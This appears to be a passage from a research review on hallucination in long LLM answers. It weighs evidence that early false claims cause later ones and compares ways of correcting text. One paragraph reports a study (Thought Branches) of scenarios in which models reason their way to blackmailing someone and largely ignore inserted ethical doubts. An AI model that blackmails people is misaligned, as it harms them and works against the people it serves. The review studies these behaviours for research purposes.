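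For nearly every model, between 73% and 78% of the answers were right in both formats or wrong in both, so at most 27% differed. Most models were right on 30% to 50% of the questions. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions wrong in its long replies, it can get at most 27 of those 60 right when asked separately. It gets the other 33 or more, over half of its errors, wrong in both formats. Correcting an earlier answer is unlikely to help with those, because the model doesn't reliably have the right answer.

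The remaining errors could depend on earlier ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues think that some do, and they regard their results as confirmation of snowballing. Accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question in a prompt to 30.1% on the fifth. It also fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and rose from 30% to 57% after four right ones. However, these figures combine equal numbers of topics from among the most and least viewed on Wikipedia. A model that has just given three wrong answers is probably answering questions about an obscure topic, so it would be likely to miss the fourth anyway.

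Chakrabarti's results show how much a mixture of this kind can matter. The relative risk for Qwen3-8B was 2.85 when answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong were included, and 1.71 when they were left out.

In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT on individual claims from biographies it had written. They turned each claim into a question with a proposed answer, and asked ChatGPT whether the answer was true or false. When they added "None of the above" as a third option, ChatGPT often stopped marking true claims as true, more often for claims from late in a biography. Because ChatGPT judged each claim without seeing the rest of the biography, earlier errors in the text can't explain the difference. ChatGPT was apparently less sure of the facts it stated later, as facts exhaustion predicts. In GPT-4 and other stronger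 models, the corresponding scores changed little from the beginning of a text to the end.

### Where in a text errors fall

Errors also often increase towards the end in other models and other kinds of text, but the reasons seem to vary. In Chakrabarti's biographies, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported claims rose from about 14% at the start to roughly 45% at the end. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the family, started at 97%, so its rate could hardly rise. Chakrabarti takes the steeper relative rise in larger models as a sign that they compound their mistakes faster. Facts exhaustion offers a simpler explanation, since a model can run out of facts about a subject only if it knows some to begin with.

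Another comparison fits both readings. Chakrabarti had 11 models write about 48 subjects taken from real chatbot conversations. Half of the subjects had a Wikipedia page. The error rate rose significantly over the course of the text in 10 of the models on subjects with a page, and in 6 on subjects without one. Chakrabarti concludes that accuracy declines even when the knowledge is available. But the subjects with a page are also the ones on which a model can start with good facts and then run out of them, while on an obscure subject it may be guessing from the first sentence.

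In image descriptions, a sentence's error rate seems to depend more on its content than on how late it comes. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a collection of captions by many models, has the fewest errors in opening sentences, which usually summarize the whole picture. The more detailed sentences that follow have more errors. After the sixth sentence the error rate falls again, probably because captions tend to close with general remarks. If errors simply accumulated, those closing sentences should have some of the highest error rates.

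*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) describes two ways of making errors appear sooner in image descriptions. One is to crop the image to about a third of its area. The other is to put two sentences of description in the prompt and ask for other details. Both leave the model with fewer details that are easy to describe, so it would run out of them earlier. Cropping may also cut objects in half and make them harder to recognize, but adding sentences to the prompt doesn't.

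Errors in summaries are harder to explain this way, because the model has the source document in its prompt and doesn't need to remember the facts. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided summaries into five equal parts and measured how well the document supported each one. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of the longest Wikipedia texts, this support score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini showed a similar decline.

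Yang and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, causes the decline. As the summaries grew longer, most of the models gave more attention to their own text and less to the document. This shift might well lead a model to build on its own mistakes, although the researchers didn't test this. Part of the decline may also come from their scoring method, which matched each claim to the single passage that best supported it, so a closing sentence that correctly combined several passages could get a low score. On the same measure, scores for summaries written by people recovered towards the end, but those were summaries of news articles, which may end differently.

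Tu and colleagues found a similar problem in biographies that GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote after being given relevant Wikipedia passages. Both models made far fewer unsupported claims than they did without the passages, but these claims still became more frequent later in the text. Tu and colleagues attribute this to error propagation without testing for it. Another possible cause is that the models used up the information in the passages and then wrote from memory.

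Even so, a shortage of remembered facts can't fully explain why a model makes errors when it has been given the document. Not every model becomes less accurate towards the end, either. Mistral-7B wrote summaries under the same conditions, and for six of the eight document lengths that Yang and colleagues tested, the last part of its summaries was at least as accurate as the average of the first four parts.

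## What happens when the first false fact is replaced

*From Architecture to Output* is the most direct test of repair in factual text. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem took errors that models had made themselves on obscure questions, replaced them with the correct facts, and had the models continue writing. They also ran a wrong-fact control, replacing the model's error with a different false fact. If a repair works because it is true, a false replacement should work less well.

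### Four versions of each answer

The researchers asked three models 200 randomly chosen questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models were ALLaM-2-7B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-27B, which reasons at length before it answers. Of the 600 responses, 128 contained a false fact and at least one later claim that built on it. The researchers dropped 17 of these because the model had hedged or refused to commit to an answer. That left 111 responses, with 72 from ALLaM (by far the smallest model), 21 from Qwen and 18 from GPT-OSS.

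The researchers first tried questions of their own, but these produced at most one usable error. The results therefore apply to questions that the models found unusually hard.

One item asks who developed Japan's first arc lamp, an early kind of electric light. The correct answer is Ichisuke Fujioka. GPT-OSS named a different engineer, then added an employer and a city where the engineer had demonstrated the lamp. The study compares four versions:

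- **Original answer:** the wrong engineer, with the employer and the city.
- **Correct fact:** the researchers cut the answer off at the wrong name, put "Ichisuke Fujioka" there instead, and had the model continue.
- **Different wrong fact:** they did the same with "Shoichi Tanaka", a plausible name that is also wrong.
- **Question alone:** they asked the question again in a new session, with a request to give the correct answer in one clear sentence.

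For the first three versions, annotators counted how many claims after the name the reference material contradicted or didn't support. Suppose (the paper doesn't print these continuations) that after "Ichisuke Fujioka" the model again names the wrong city. That version would have one downstream error. If after "Shoichi Tanaka" the model only explains correctly how an arc lamp works, that version would have none, even though it still credits the wrong person.

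Two annotators scored every version without knowing which version they were reading, and they almost always agreed on whether it contained a downstream error. If a model refused to continue after a replacement, the researchers treated the result as missing, since a refusal contains no claims. They had set a threshold before scoring began. The correct fact had to lower the share of answers with a downstream error by at least 20 percentage points.

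### Both replacements reduced later errors

The correct fact lowered that share by 44 points. The average number of false claims after the first one fell from 1.70 to 0.75.

| Model | Items | With a downstream error, original | With a downstream error, correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-2-7B | 69 | 94.2% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 100% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18 | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| All | 106 | 92.5% | 48.1% |

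The table leaves out five refusals. With only 18 items, the drop for GPT-OSS could be due to chance. Shorter text doesn't explain the improvement, because the median continuation had 29 words in the original answers and 28 after the correct fact. But the annotators counted only the claims that failed, so the continuations after the correct fact may have contained fewer checkable claims.

Replacing the first false fact with a different wrong one worked about as well as correcting it. On the 97 items where the models refused neither replacement, 54.6% of the answers were free of downstream errors after the correct fact and 60.8% after the wrong one. In the published counts, 40 items had no downstream errors after either replacement, 25 had errors after both, 13 were error-free only after the correct fact, and 19 only after the wrong one. If the two replacements worked equally well, a split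 at least as uneven as 13 to 19 would arise by chance about 38% of the time. The average number of false claims was instead slightly lower after the correct fact (0.66) than after the wrong one (0.76), but that difference was not significant either. The second annotator's scores lead to the same conclusions.

An experiment of this size could miss a small benefit from using a correct fact as the replacement. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the same counts, runs from a 5-point advantage for the correct fact to an 18-point advantage for the wrong one. So using a correct fact might explain a few points of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

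Substituting the correct fact still helps readers much more than substituting a different wrong one, because it corrects the claim itself. Counting the first claim, the original answers contained about 2.7 false claims on average, the answers with a different wrong fact about 1.8, and the answers with the correct fact about 0.75.

Two results hint that the truth of the replacement fact affected what the models wrote next. The models refused to continue 12 times after the wrong fact and 5 times after the correct one, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. On the 14 items where Qwen accepted both replacements, it made later errors on 7 after the wrong fact and on 3 after the correct one.

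The hint from Qwen mostly disappears when the items it refused after the wrong fact are included. Qwen continued from the correct fact on 19 items and made errors on 8 of them. Only 3 of those 8 are among the 14 items it continued from both facts, so the other 5 must be the items that were left out because Qwen refused only after the wrong fact. Over all 19 items, Qwen's answers contained downstream errors 8 times after the correct fact and 7 times after the wrong one.

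### The models did not know the answers

When asked the questions alone, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly, and only 1 of the 50 for which the correct fact had removed every later error. Sadi and colleagues had expected correct answers in those cases, which would have suggested that the first error was keeping the models from using information they had learned.

This makes it less surprising that so many errors remained. A model that has never connected Fujioka with the arc lamp won't be able to infer from the name where Fujioka demonstrated one, though it may still treat the name as correct. In the paper's other study, transformers repeated a planted false statement more often than comparable models of a different design, even when both kinds had learned the correct fact.

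The benefit of a false replacement is harder to explain, and the researchers leave two explanations open. One is that the original wrong fact led to a chain of further claims, which any replacement breaks. For instance, GPT-OSS may strongly associate the engineer it named with a certain company, so it goes on to name that company too. It may have no such associations with the replacement name, "Shoichi Tanaka". In that case, the false employer is a dependent error caused by the first false claim.

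The other explanation is that the model invented some of the later claims independently of the first error and happened to produce them less often after a new prefix. GPT-OSS might sometimes add a made-up city whatever name comes before it, and the original answer might have been one of those times. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the original error is a cause of the later ones only under the first.

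### Choosing answers that have already gone wrong

The way the items were chosen makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. The experiment included an answer only if the model had already built on its error. The original answers were therefore almost certain to contain downstream errors, and nearly any change could only reduce their number.

Suppose half of all continuations on questions this hard contain an error, regardless of the name they start from. If researchers collected only the answers with errors and had the model write new endings, the error rate would fall from 100% to about 50%. Replacing the name would have had no effect, yet the result would look much like the one Sadi and colleagues reported.

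Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark that tests AI agents with and without written instructions called skills. In cases where the agents had succeeded at least 80% of the time without a skill, adding one seemed to lower their success rate by 16.1 percentage points. On trials not used to choose those cases, the drop was 0.5 points. Many of the cases had qualified partly because the agents got lucky in the trials without a skill.

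Sadi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, so random sampling had little effect. But changing a name can still lead the model to generate different text, and only the original text was selected for containing errors.

The selection affects both replacements equally, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between the correct fact and the wrong one. But it does make the drop from 92.5% to 48.1% an unreliable measure of what the first error caused. A fair measure would also require the model to write several new endings with its own wrong fact left in place. If about 90% of those endings contained errors, that would show that the original fact caused them, whereas if about half did, the drop would be explained by writing a new ending rather than by replacing the fact.

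The models still got 109 of the 111 questions wrong when asked again in different words, so the first errors were not accidents. Nobody retested the later claims, such as the employer and the city, so those could be less stable.

An older study of reasoning, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), did include a control for fresh starts. It had a model go back to a known mistake in its reasoning and continue differently from there, then compared this with going back to a random step. It also reported separately on problems where the final answer had been right despite a mistake along the way. On a word-sorting task, 23.5% of the wrong answers became right, but 11.1% of the right answers became wrong, which an experiment that starts only from bad answers can't detect.

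The same difficulty affects a second test by Chakrabarti, because it included only answers that originally had two unsupported claims in a row. Chakrabarti used the stronger model to adjust the word choice only between those claims. This prevented between 21% and 60% of the second unsupported claims, depending on the model and the strength of the change.

In Qwen3-8B, the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of second unsupported claims. But in this model's ordinary answers that mix supported and unsupported claims, only about half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are themselves unsupported. Generating the second claim again, without replacing the first, might therefore have avoided up to half of the errors. Chance could explain the whole effect in this model, although the comparison is rough because the selected passages were probably harder than average.

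Chakrabarti's larger test, which covered the rest of the answer, was better controlled because it included the reverse adjustment. In four of the six models, the reverse adjustment either barely reduced errors or increased them, so merely disturbing the text doesn't seem to be enough to improve it.

### Correcting a chain of reasoning

A correction can also fail when the model accepts it. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) corrected the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They took 40 cases that had ended in a false answer to a question about RFCs, the documents that define the internet's technical standards. For each case, they used OpenAI's o3 to write a correction in the style of the model's own reasoning. They inserted the correction before, at or after the first false claim, deleted everything after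 it, and let a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 continue.

The model adopted about 72% of the corrections but reversed the false outcome in only 22.5% of cases. In one example, the model accepted the correction and dropped a wrong claim that would have followed, but its answer still contained another error. In another, it rejected the correction and then invented something new.

This looks much worse than Sadi and colleagues' result, but the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues judged whether the final answer still contained any factual error after a long chain of reasoning, in which the model had many chances to make one. Some of their questions also contained false statements, and correcting the reasoning leaves those statements in the prefix. They also kept only questions on which the model behaved consistently over several attempts. This left less room for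 a lucky recovery, so their figure may be less inflated by selection.

The researchers did not insert false "corrections" into the 40 failed cases, so we don't know whether the corrections that worked did so because they were true. They did insert false claims into 30 cases that had ended in a correct answer. The model sometimes carried the false claim through to its answer and sometimes dropped it after a few steps.

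Lu and colleagues think many corrections failed because they didn't come from the model's own knowledge. A related concern applies to any experiment that edits a model's text by hand. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which models reason their way to blackmailing someone. Inserting a handwritten sentence that expressed doubt or an ethical concern barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings worked much better if the model itself had produced them at that point, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether. The handwritten sentences often fitted the surrounding text poorly, and the models ignored or soon overrode them.

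Testing with handwritten corrections may therefore underestimate how much a model's later text depends on its earlier text. But it is probably the right way to test whether repair works in practice, because a system that looks up the correct name on the web will also insert words the model was unlikely to write.

### When the model knows the truth

The results of Sadi and colleagues don't refute the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues described, in which models rejected most of their own false claims when asked about them separately. A correct fact can help a model only if the model has learned related facts. If GPT-OSS had learned about Fujioka's career, the name might well have led it to the right employer and city, which "Shoichi Tanaka" could not have done. The experiment had little chance of showing such an advantage because the models had learned almost none of the answers.

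Asking the question alone also tests only whether a model can produce the first fact, not whether it would reject the false claims that followed. GPT-OSS might be unable to name Fujioka but still deny, in a new session, that the engineer it had named ever worked for that employer. If so, the false claim about the employer would count as snowballing even in the strict sense. Sadi and colleagues never asked the models about the later claims separately, so their study doesn't show how many the models would have rejected.

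How often models make errors despite knowing the relevant facts depends heavily on the questions. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and also answered separate questions about the two facts that decided each choice. In one Claude configuration, about 61% of the wrong choices were on items where the model got both facts right. At most 5.5% of the errors came from complete ignorance of the facts. On SimpleQA, by contrast, nearly all the errors that Sadi and colleagues studied involved an answer the model couldn't give.

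In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked at how a model begins its answer to a trivia question. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the correct answer under any of its names. For Saint Basil's Cathedral, they counted both "Saint" and "St". The total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, and this share was higher for larger models.

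These figures probably overstate how often the models knew the answer. In about 80% of such cases, the model began with a suitable token and then went wrong, as when the answer was Adam Smith and it wrote Adam Levine. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that a model was about to name the economist. In the clearer cases, the model gave the right answer's tokens a substantial probability but began with a different one. These made up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers, but they show that a model can start on a false answer when it could have given a correct one. Yeom and colleagues found that, in these cases, larger models gave the wrong token a higher probability than smaller ones did after training to follow instructions, but not before.

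Sadi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment using only questions that each model answers correctly when asked alone. The comparison of short and long answers by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggests that models do get some of these questions wrong in longer answers. The researchers would again compare replacing the first false fact with the correct one and replacing it with a different wrong one. If a first error keeps a model from using what it knows, the correct fact should leave clearly fewer errors than the wrong one.

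That experiment would need more items, roughly 260 for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage for the correct fact, if the two replacements again gave different results on about a third of items. It should also include new endings written from the model's own uncorrected error, so that the benefit of rewriting the ending isn't mistaken for the benefit of correcting the fact.

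## How soon, and how often, a correction has to come

In *From Architecture to Output*, about half of the answers still contained later errors after the first false fact was removed. This fits the third view, that a single correction usually comes too late or does too little.

A late correction does lasting harm only if false text stays in the prefix. Suppose a detector flags the word "novelist" in Edda Marlow's biography only after the model has also written the titles of two novels. If the system deletes everything from "novelist" onwards, writes "mapmaker" and lets the model continue, the delay only wastes some text, because the prefix is now the same as if the detector had flagged the word at once. If the system replaces "novelist" but leaves the titles in place, the prefix still contains false text.

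A correction is not enough if something other than the deleted text leads the model back into error. The cause could be the wording of the question or a gap in the model's knowledge.

A direct test of timing would be to correct the same false claim after different delays, with and without deleting the text written since the claim, and count the false claims that follow. The closest experiments used image descriptions, the internal activations of small models, or answers only a few words long.

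### Cleaning one sentence of an image description

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing invented objects from a single sentence improves the rest of an image description. They had a model write five versions of the next sentence. A program extracted the objects each version mentioned, and an object detector checked whether those objects were in the picture. The researchers kept a version without invented objects and let the model continue from it.

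In one experiment, Peng and colleagues did this only for the second sentence, and in another only for the third. Both times, later sentences mentioned fewer invented objects and more real ones than in the model's default descriptions. Peng and colleagues call the reduction in invented objects significant, but they show it only in graphs and don't give its size in the text.

The two versions differ in more than the first error, so comparing them doesn't isolate that error's effect. The default description always uses the most likely token, while the clean sentence is one of five random samples. A sentence that mentions few objects is also more likely to pass the check, because it has fewer chances to be wrong, and it would leave more of the picture's real objects for later sentences to describe. Facts exhaustion would then predict the observed result, more real objects and fewer invented ones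 later on, even if errors never spread.

A fairer comparison would start from two sampled sentences that mention about the same number of objects, one with an invented object and one without. A third sentence with a different invented object would be the wrong-fact control.

Peng and colleagues also state that hallucinations mostly emerge early in a text, but in their own analysis of 300 images, invented objects became more common as the descriptions went on, until roughly the last tenth, where the model tended to write about mood and atmosphere. Since most errors in image descriptions don't occur early, the case for acting early depends on early errors causing later ones.

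The pattern may differ when a model answers a question about a picture. In *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026), the false passages in 270 such answers were mostly in the first fifth of the text. They typically lasted 50 to 70 tokens, and the answers could be up to 512 tokens long, so many of these errors apparently stopped before the end.

### Checking every sentence

Peng and colleagues then applied the check to every sentence written by LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that takes images as input. The share of its descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 52.7% to 33.5%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 27.9% to 17.6%.

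A third of the descriptions still contained an invented object, although the system had checked each sentence. The detector probably missed some, and sometimes all five versions of a sentence may have contained one. The result can't show whether one error leads to others, because the check removes invented objects whatever their cause. The researchers don't report what share of descriptions contained an invented object when only one sentence was corrected, so the benefit of the additional corrections is unknown.

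Sampling five versions of every sentence is slow, so they used the same procedure to make training data. Each training example paired a clean sentence with a false one that could follow the same text, and the model learned to prefer the clean one. After training, 4.3% of its descriptions contained an invented object. The figure was 5.3% when the same number of pairs came only from the first false sentence in each description.

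Training on examples of first errors alone therefore gave the model nearly all the benefit of training on examples from the whole text. This doesn't mean that correcting the first error in an answer is nearly enough, because the training changed how the model wrote every sentence.

The text that came before the training pairs mattered more. The final rate was 4.3% when that text was clean, 8.6% when it was the model's ordinary output, and 14.3% when it contained invented objects. Peng and colleagues take this as further evidence for intervening at the first error. Another explanation is that training on clean text better prepares the model for use, when it will mostly be continuing clean text because it has been trained to avoid inventions. The experiment tests what a model learns from training, so it doesn't measure the effect of a correction made during writing.

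### Rescuing a false answer from the inside

Akarlar provides the most explicit evidence that one correction is not enough, using a method called activation patching. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. An experimenter records the activations in one run and copies some of them into another run at a chosen layer and step. The second run continues from the altered state. If its outcome changes, the copied activations must carry information that affects the outcome.

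Akarlar looked for prompts that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes completed truthfully and sometimes falsely. For example, it sometimes correctly named Myanmar's capital as Naypyidaw and sometimes named it as Yangon. Of 61 prompts, 27 gave at least two true and two false completions in 20 attempts. For eight of these, Akarlar copied activations from a true run into a false one to try to correct it, and from a false run into a true one to try to make it false.

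A single patch turned up to 87.5% of the true runs false but corrected at most 33.3% of the false ones. Patches at layer 20 corrected 29.2% of false runs when applied at step 1 but only 12.5% at step 3. A separate test at that layer produced the result described earlier, that patching four steps in a row worked better than patching once. Akarlar compares a false answer to a basin that a model enters easily and can leave only with a sustained push.

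These results are too noisy to support that picture. The paper gives four different rescue rates for the same single patch, at layer 20 and step 1:

| Part of the study | Rescued | Trials out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of patches over several steps | 12.5% | 3 |
| Comparison of all 28 layers | 20.8% | 5 |
| Comparison of different steps | 29.2% | 7 |
| Comparison with control patches | 33.3% | 8 |

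The apparent gain from patching four steps instead of one, from 12.5% to 33.3%, is no larger than the spread among these results for a single patch, which reached 33.3% in another test. The derailing rate is just as unstable. The same layer and step gave 87.5% in one part of the study and 58.3% in another.

Of the 28 layers tested, layer 24 had the highest rescue rate, 33.3%. The average over all layers was 16.0%, not far above the 10.4% of new completions that were true without any patch. If every layer had an underlying rescue rate of 16%, at least one of the 28 would reach 33.3% by chance more than half the time.

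Derailing was much more common, averaging 68.5%, but Akarlar doesn't report how often true runs go wrong without a patch. False answers made up 55% of ordinary completions across all 27 prompts, and true answers were rare on the eight prompts used for patching, so almost any disturbance might send the model back to its usual false answer. Copying activations from one true run into another would have shown how much of the derailing came from the false activations.

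Even if this result were reliable, it would not show that repairing text is ineffective. The patches change only the model's activations, and they come after the two runs have written different first tokens, so a run that has begun to write "Yangon" keeps that word in its text. If a system replaces the word in the prefix, the model recomputes its activations from the corrected text. So if false answers do trap a model in this way, that is a reason to repair the text itself.

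Correcting a false claim would be less useful if the model had settled on a false answer before it wrote anything, as Cox and colleagues' results suggest can happen. Akarlar found that activations from the prompt alone predicted how often the model would complete it falsely, with a correlation of 0.78 between predicted and actual rates. But the prediction mostly depended on the kind of prompt. Among prompts about invented things, such as the "Krasnov Effect" in quantum mechanics, it was no better than chance. The activations seem to reflect the risk of a certain kind of question rather than a commitment to a particular false answer.

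### Changing only the first step

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, made a single edit at the very start of an answer. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters short factual questions and collected the ones where the model didn't rank the expected first token of the answer highest. A model gives each possible token a score $z$, and the expected token loses when this margin is negative:

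$$M = z_{\text{expected}} - z_{\text{strongest alternative}}$$

The researchers changed the model's final activations so that the expected token got as much support as such tokens typically get when the model answers correctly. They did this only for the first token, then let the model continue normally.

The edit produced the expected first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of these cases, depending on the model, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%. This experiment does concern false claims in text, and a correct first token often did not lead to a correct full answer. This may be because several names can start with the same token, such as "Adam".

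A repair system should insert the whole correct name, as Sadi and colleagues did. The edit can't repair errors by itself, because it requires the right answer in advance. The answers in the experiment were also too short to show how a correct first fact would affect the claims after it.

The edit changed only one token, but it still helped considerably. In a further test on five Qwen3 models, Ruscio and Thompson left out the edit but still required the first token to contain a letter or digit, as in the main experiment. The models then answered 1.5% to 5.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.7% to 37.1% with the edit.

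A single early change can have a much larger effect when it alters how the model approaches a problem. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to answer mathematical word problems without explanation, and it got 24.5% right. When they switched on one internal feature associated with reasoning, at the first step only, the model began to work through the problems in writing and its accuracy rose to 73.3%.

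When the researchers switched on the same feature after the first step, the effect dropped sharply and soon almost disappeared. With ten features, it faded more gradually. He et al. suggest that a late change may come when the model has nearly reached an answer, and some of its direct answers were only about three tokens long. A biography leaves much more room for a later change to work. Their experiment was also about starting to reason and involved no false claim to correct, but it shows that the effect of one brief intervention can last through a whole answer.

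### The first token of a false claim is easiest to detect

Even if a system can delete text and go back, it first has to find where the error began. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined how this depends on the position of a token within a false passage. They used responses from four models, released in 2023, in which annotators had marked the false passages. For each token, they calculated several measures of the model's uncertainty, including entropy:

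$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability the model gave to token $v$. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it strongly favors one.

The first token of a false passage had higher entropy than a true token nearly 80% of the time. For the tokens after it, none of the measures did much better than the 50% expected from chance. A model might give similar probabilities to "novelist", "painter" and "mapmaker", but strongly favor one continuation once it has written "novelist who wrote". A detector that relies on this uncertainty therefore has the best chance of catching a false claim at its first token. If it misses that token, it may miss the rest of the claim too. A system that checks claims against the web, during writing or afterwards, doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty.

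The signal is less reliable than the average suggests, because it varied greatly between responses. Snel and Oh also compared the first tokens of false passages with true tokens of all kinds, many of which are easy to predict. A model can also be uncertain about the first token of a true name or date, so a comparison with those would have been a harder test.

The pattern held for both the first false passage in a response and later ones. So the study gives a reason to catch each false claim at its beginning, but it doesn't show that the first false claim in an answer is easier to detect than the others. Chakrabarti's results with semantic entropy do suggest that it is.

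### Early and late errors in reasoning

If early errors do the most harm, a system with a limited number of corrections should use them at the beginning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) supports this for models that reason step by step. In its experiment, a model was given either the correct conclusion as its first step or a slightly altered version that was wrong. The wrong version greatly reduced the accuracy of the final answers, but this doesn't show that a later error would do less harm.

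*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found that later errors were at least as harmful as earlier ones. When the researchers changed a number in the solution to a mathematics problem, accuracy fell by about 60% whether the change came at the second, third or fourth step. When they replaced an operator, such as a plus sign, accuracy fell by about 70% for the earliest reported error and 81% for the latest. Late errors are probably so harmful because they feed almost directly into the answer and leave the model few steps to correct them.

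These experiments measured only whether the final answer was right. In a biography every claim counts, so an early error can do more damage because more text follows it. The damage also depends on what the error is. Little else in a biography depends on the person's birthday, so a wrong one is unlikely to cause many other errors, even if it comes early.

*CheckRLM* (2026) describes a system that checked GPT-4o's reasoning on questions that require several facts. The system made most of its corrections in the first two rounds of checking, and the researchers take this as a sign that it stopped errors before they could spread. But they didn't deliberately delay some corrections for comparison, so the study doesn't show that correcting early worked better.

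### When a model keeps returning to the same error

The strongest support for the third view comes from *Answer Engineering* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites a model's reasoning about medical cases as the model writes. In one case, the model kept settling on a diagnosis of sudden hearing loss before it had properly worked through two tuning-fork tests. The system rewrote the opening so that it no longer began with the diagnosis, but the model soon returned to it, and did so again after further rewriting.

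The deleted words can't explain why the model went back to the diagnosis. The description of the patient probably led it to the same conclusion each time. If so, the example also fits the view that later errors have their own causes. One correction wasn't enough because the cause was still in the prompt or the model, and correcting the text again would not remove it.

These cases come from an account of the system's failures, so they don't show how often repeated correction fails. The system was also enforcing an order of reasoning rather than replacing a false fact. Still, in some of the cases the model had reached the right result on its own and repeated rewriting displaced it, so a system that corrects more often also has more chances to do harm.

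### Intervening at every step

Several studies of images and video compare constant intervention with intervention only where the risk of error seems high. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive decoding, which runs a model twice for each token, the second time on a distorted input, such as a blurred picture, that makes hallucination more likely. It then lowers the scores of tokens that the distorted run favors. Researchers normally apply it at every step, but this can spoil descriptions that would have been correct. With Qwen3-VL-8B, four of the five versions that Hu and colleagues tried produced more descriptions with invented objects than ordinary sampling.

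Their system, HALMES, monitors how the model divides its attention between the picture, the prompt and its own text. It turns on contrastive decoding when the pattern resembles those that come before invented objects, which happened at about 70% of steps. To check that the benefit came from choosing the right steps, the researchers also applied the method at a random 70% of steps, and in a fixed cycle of seven steps on and three off. These are the averages for 100 images over the five versions of contrastive decoding:

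| Contrastive decoding | Mentioned objects that were invented | Descriptions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.45% | 37.02% | 38.77% |
| At every step | 13.11% | 36.44% | 40.68% |
| At random steps (70%) | 14.60% | 36.85% | 40.80% |
| In a fixed cycle (70%) | 14.67% | 36.48% | 41.03% |
| At steps chosen by HALMES | 12.29% | 32.40% | 44.81% |

Intervening at steps chosen by risk worked better than intervening at the same number of random or periodic steps. These controls test the value of targeting better than a comparison with constant intervention alone. However, the advantage was only about four descriptions in a hundred, on a small set of images.

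In a larger test on similar images, HALMES reduced invented objects with all five versions of contrastive decoding in both models tested. Results were mixed on a second benchmark, where the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses containing a hallucination rose for two of the five versions.

HALMES tries to stop a model before it names an invented object, and does not repair text already written. It therefore provides evidence about where to intervene, but not about whether repairing a first error prevents later ones. Hu and colleagues also assumed that errors spread when they designed it. In training the detector, they discarded every real object mentioned after an invented one, because the earlier error might already have affected the later text. The training data therefore contained no examples of a successful recovery, so the detector may intervene too readily after an error.

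*STEAR* (2026) found that constant intervention did more harm in models that describe video. Its system normally gives the model more visual evidence when the model is uncertain about a token. When the researchers intervened at every token instead, the score on one hallucination benchmark fell from 54.77 to 48.41, and on another from 44.14 to 41.91. They think the unnecessary interventions disturbed steps that were already stable.

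In *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026), a second model inserts text into a draft model's reasoning. A few well-timed insertions helped, but adding more didn't keep raising accuracy. According to the researchers, some of the additional insertions came after the draft model had already committed to an answer, and others interrupted reasoning that was correct or could still have recovered.

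A system that corrects claims as it writes also needs some protection against loops, in which one correction triggers another. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that inserts a correction into an answer when a detector flags a claim. The corrections reduced hallucinations overall, but in an earlier version the detector occasionally fired again right after a correction, and the corrections repeated until the answer became incoherent. Adding line breaks after each correction solved the problem.

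Judging how often a system should intervene therefore requires measuring the harm corrections do as well as the errors they remove. Huang proposes a test that would measure both. Researchers would first let the model write without correction, find the answers that go wrong partway through, and separate those that recover by the end from those that don't. They would then apply the same correction to both groups and count how many failures it fixes and how many recoveries it prevents.

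## Correcting during writing compared with correcting afterwards

A system can correct an answer while the model is writing it or after the draft is finished. If false claims lead to further ones, correcting during writing should leave fewer errors, because the model writes each new sentence after text that the system has already corrected. Revising a finished draft can't prevent these further errors, so the system has to find each one separately.

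The size of this advantage depends on the checker. Suppose it catches and repairs any false claim with probability $c$, and that a first false claim leads to $D$ dependent errors, none of which would appear if the system repaired that claim at once. Revising the finished draft leaves $(1-c)D$ of the dependent errors on average. Correcting during writing leaves some only when the checker also missed the first claim, which makes $(1-c)^2D$. The difference is

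$$(1-c)D - (1-c)^2D = c(1-c)D$$

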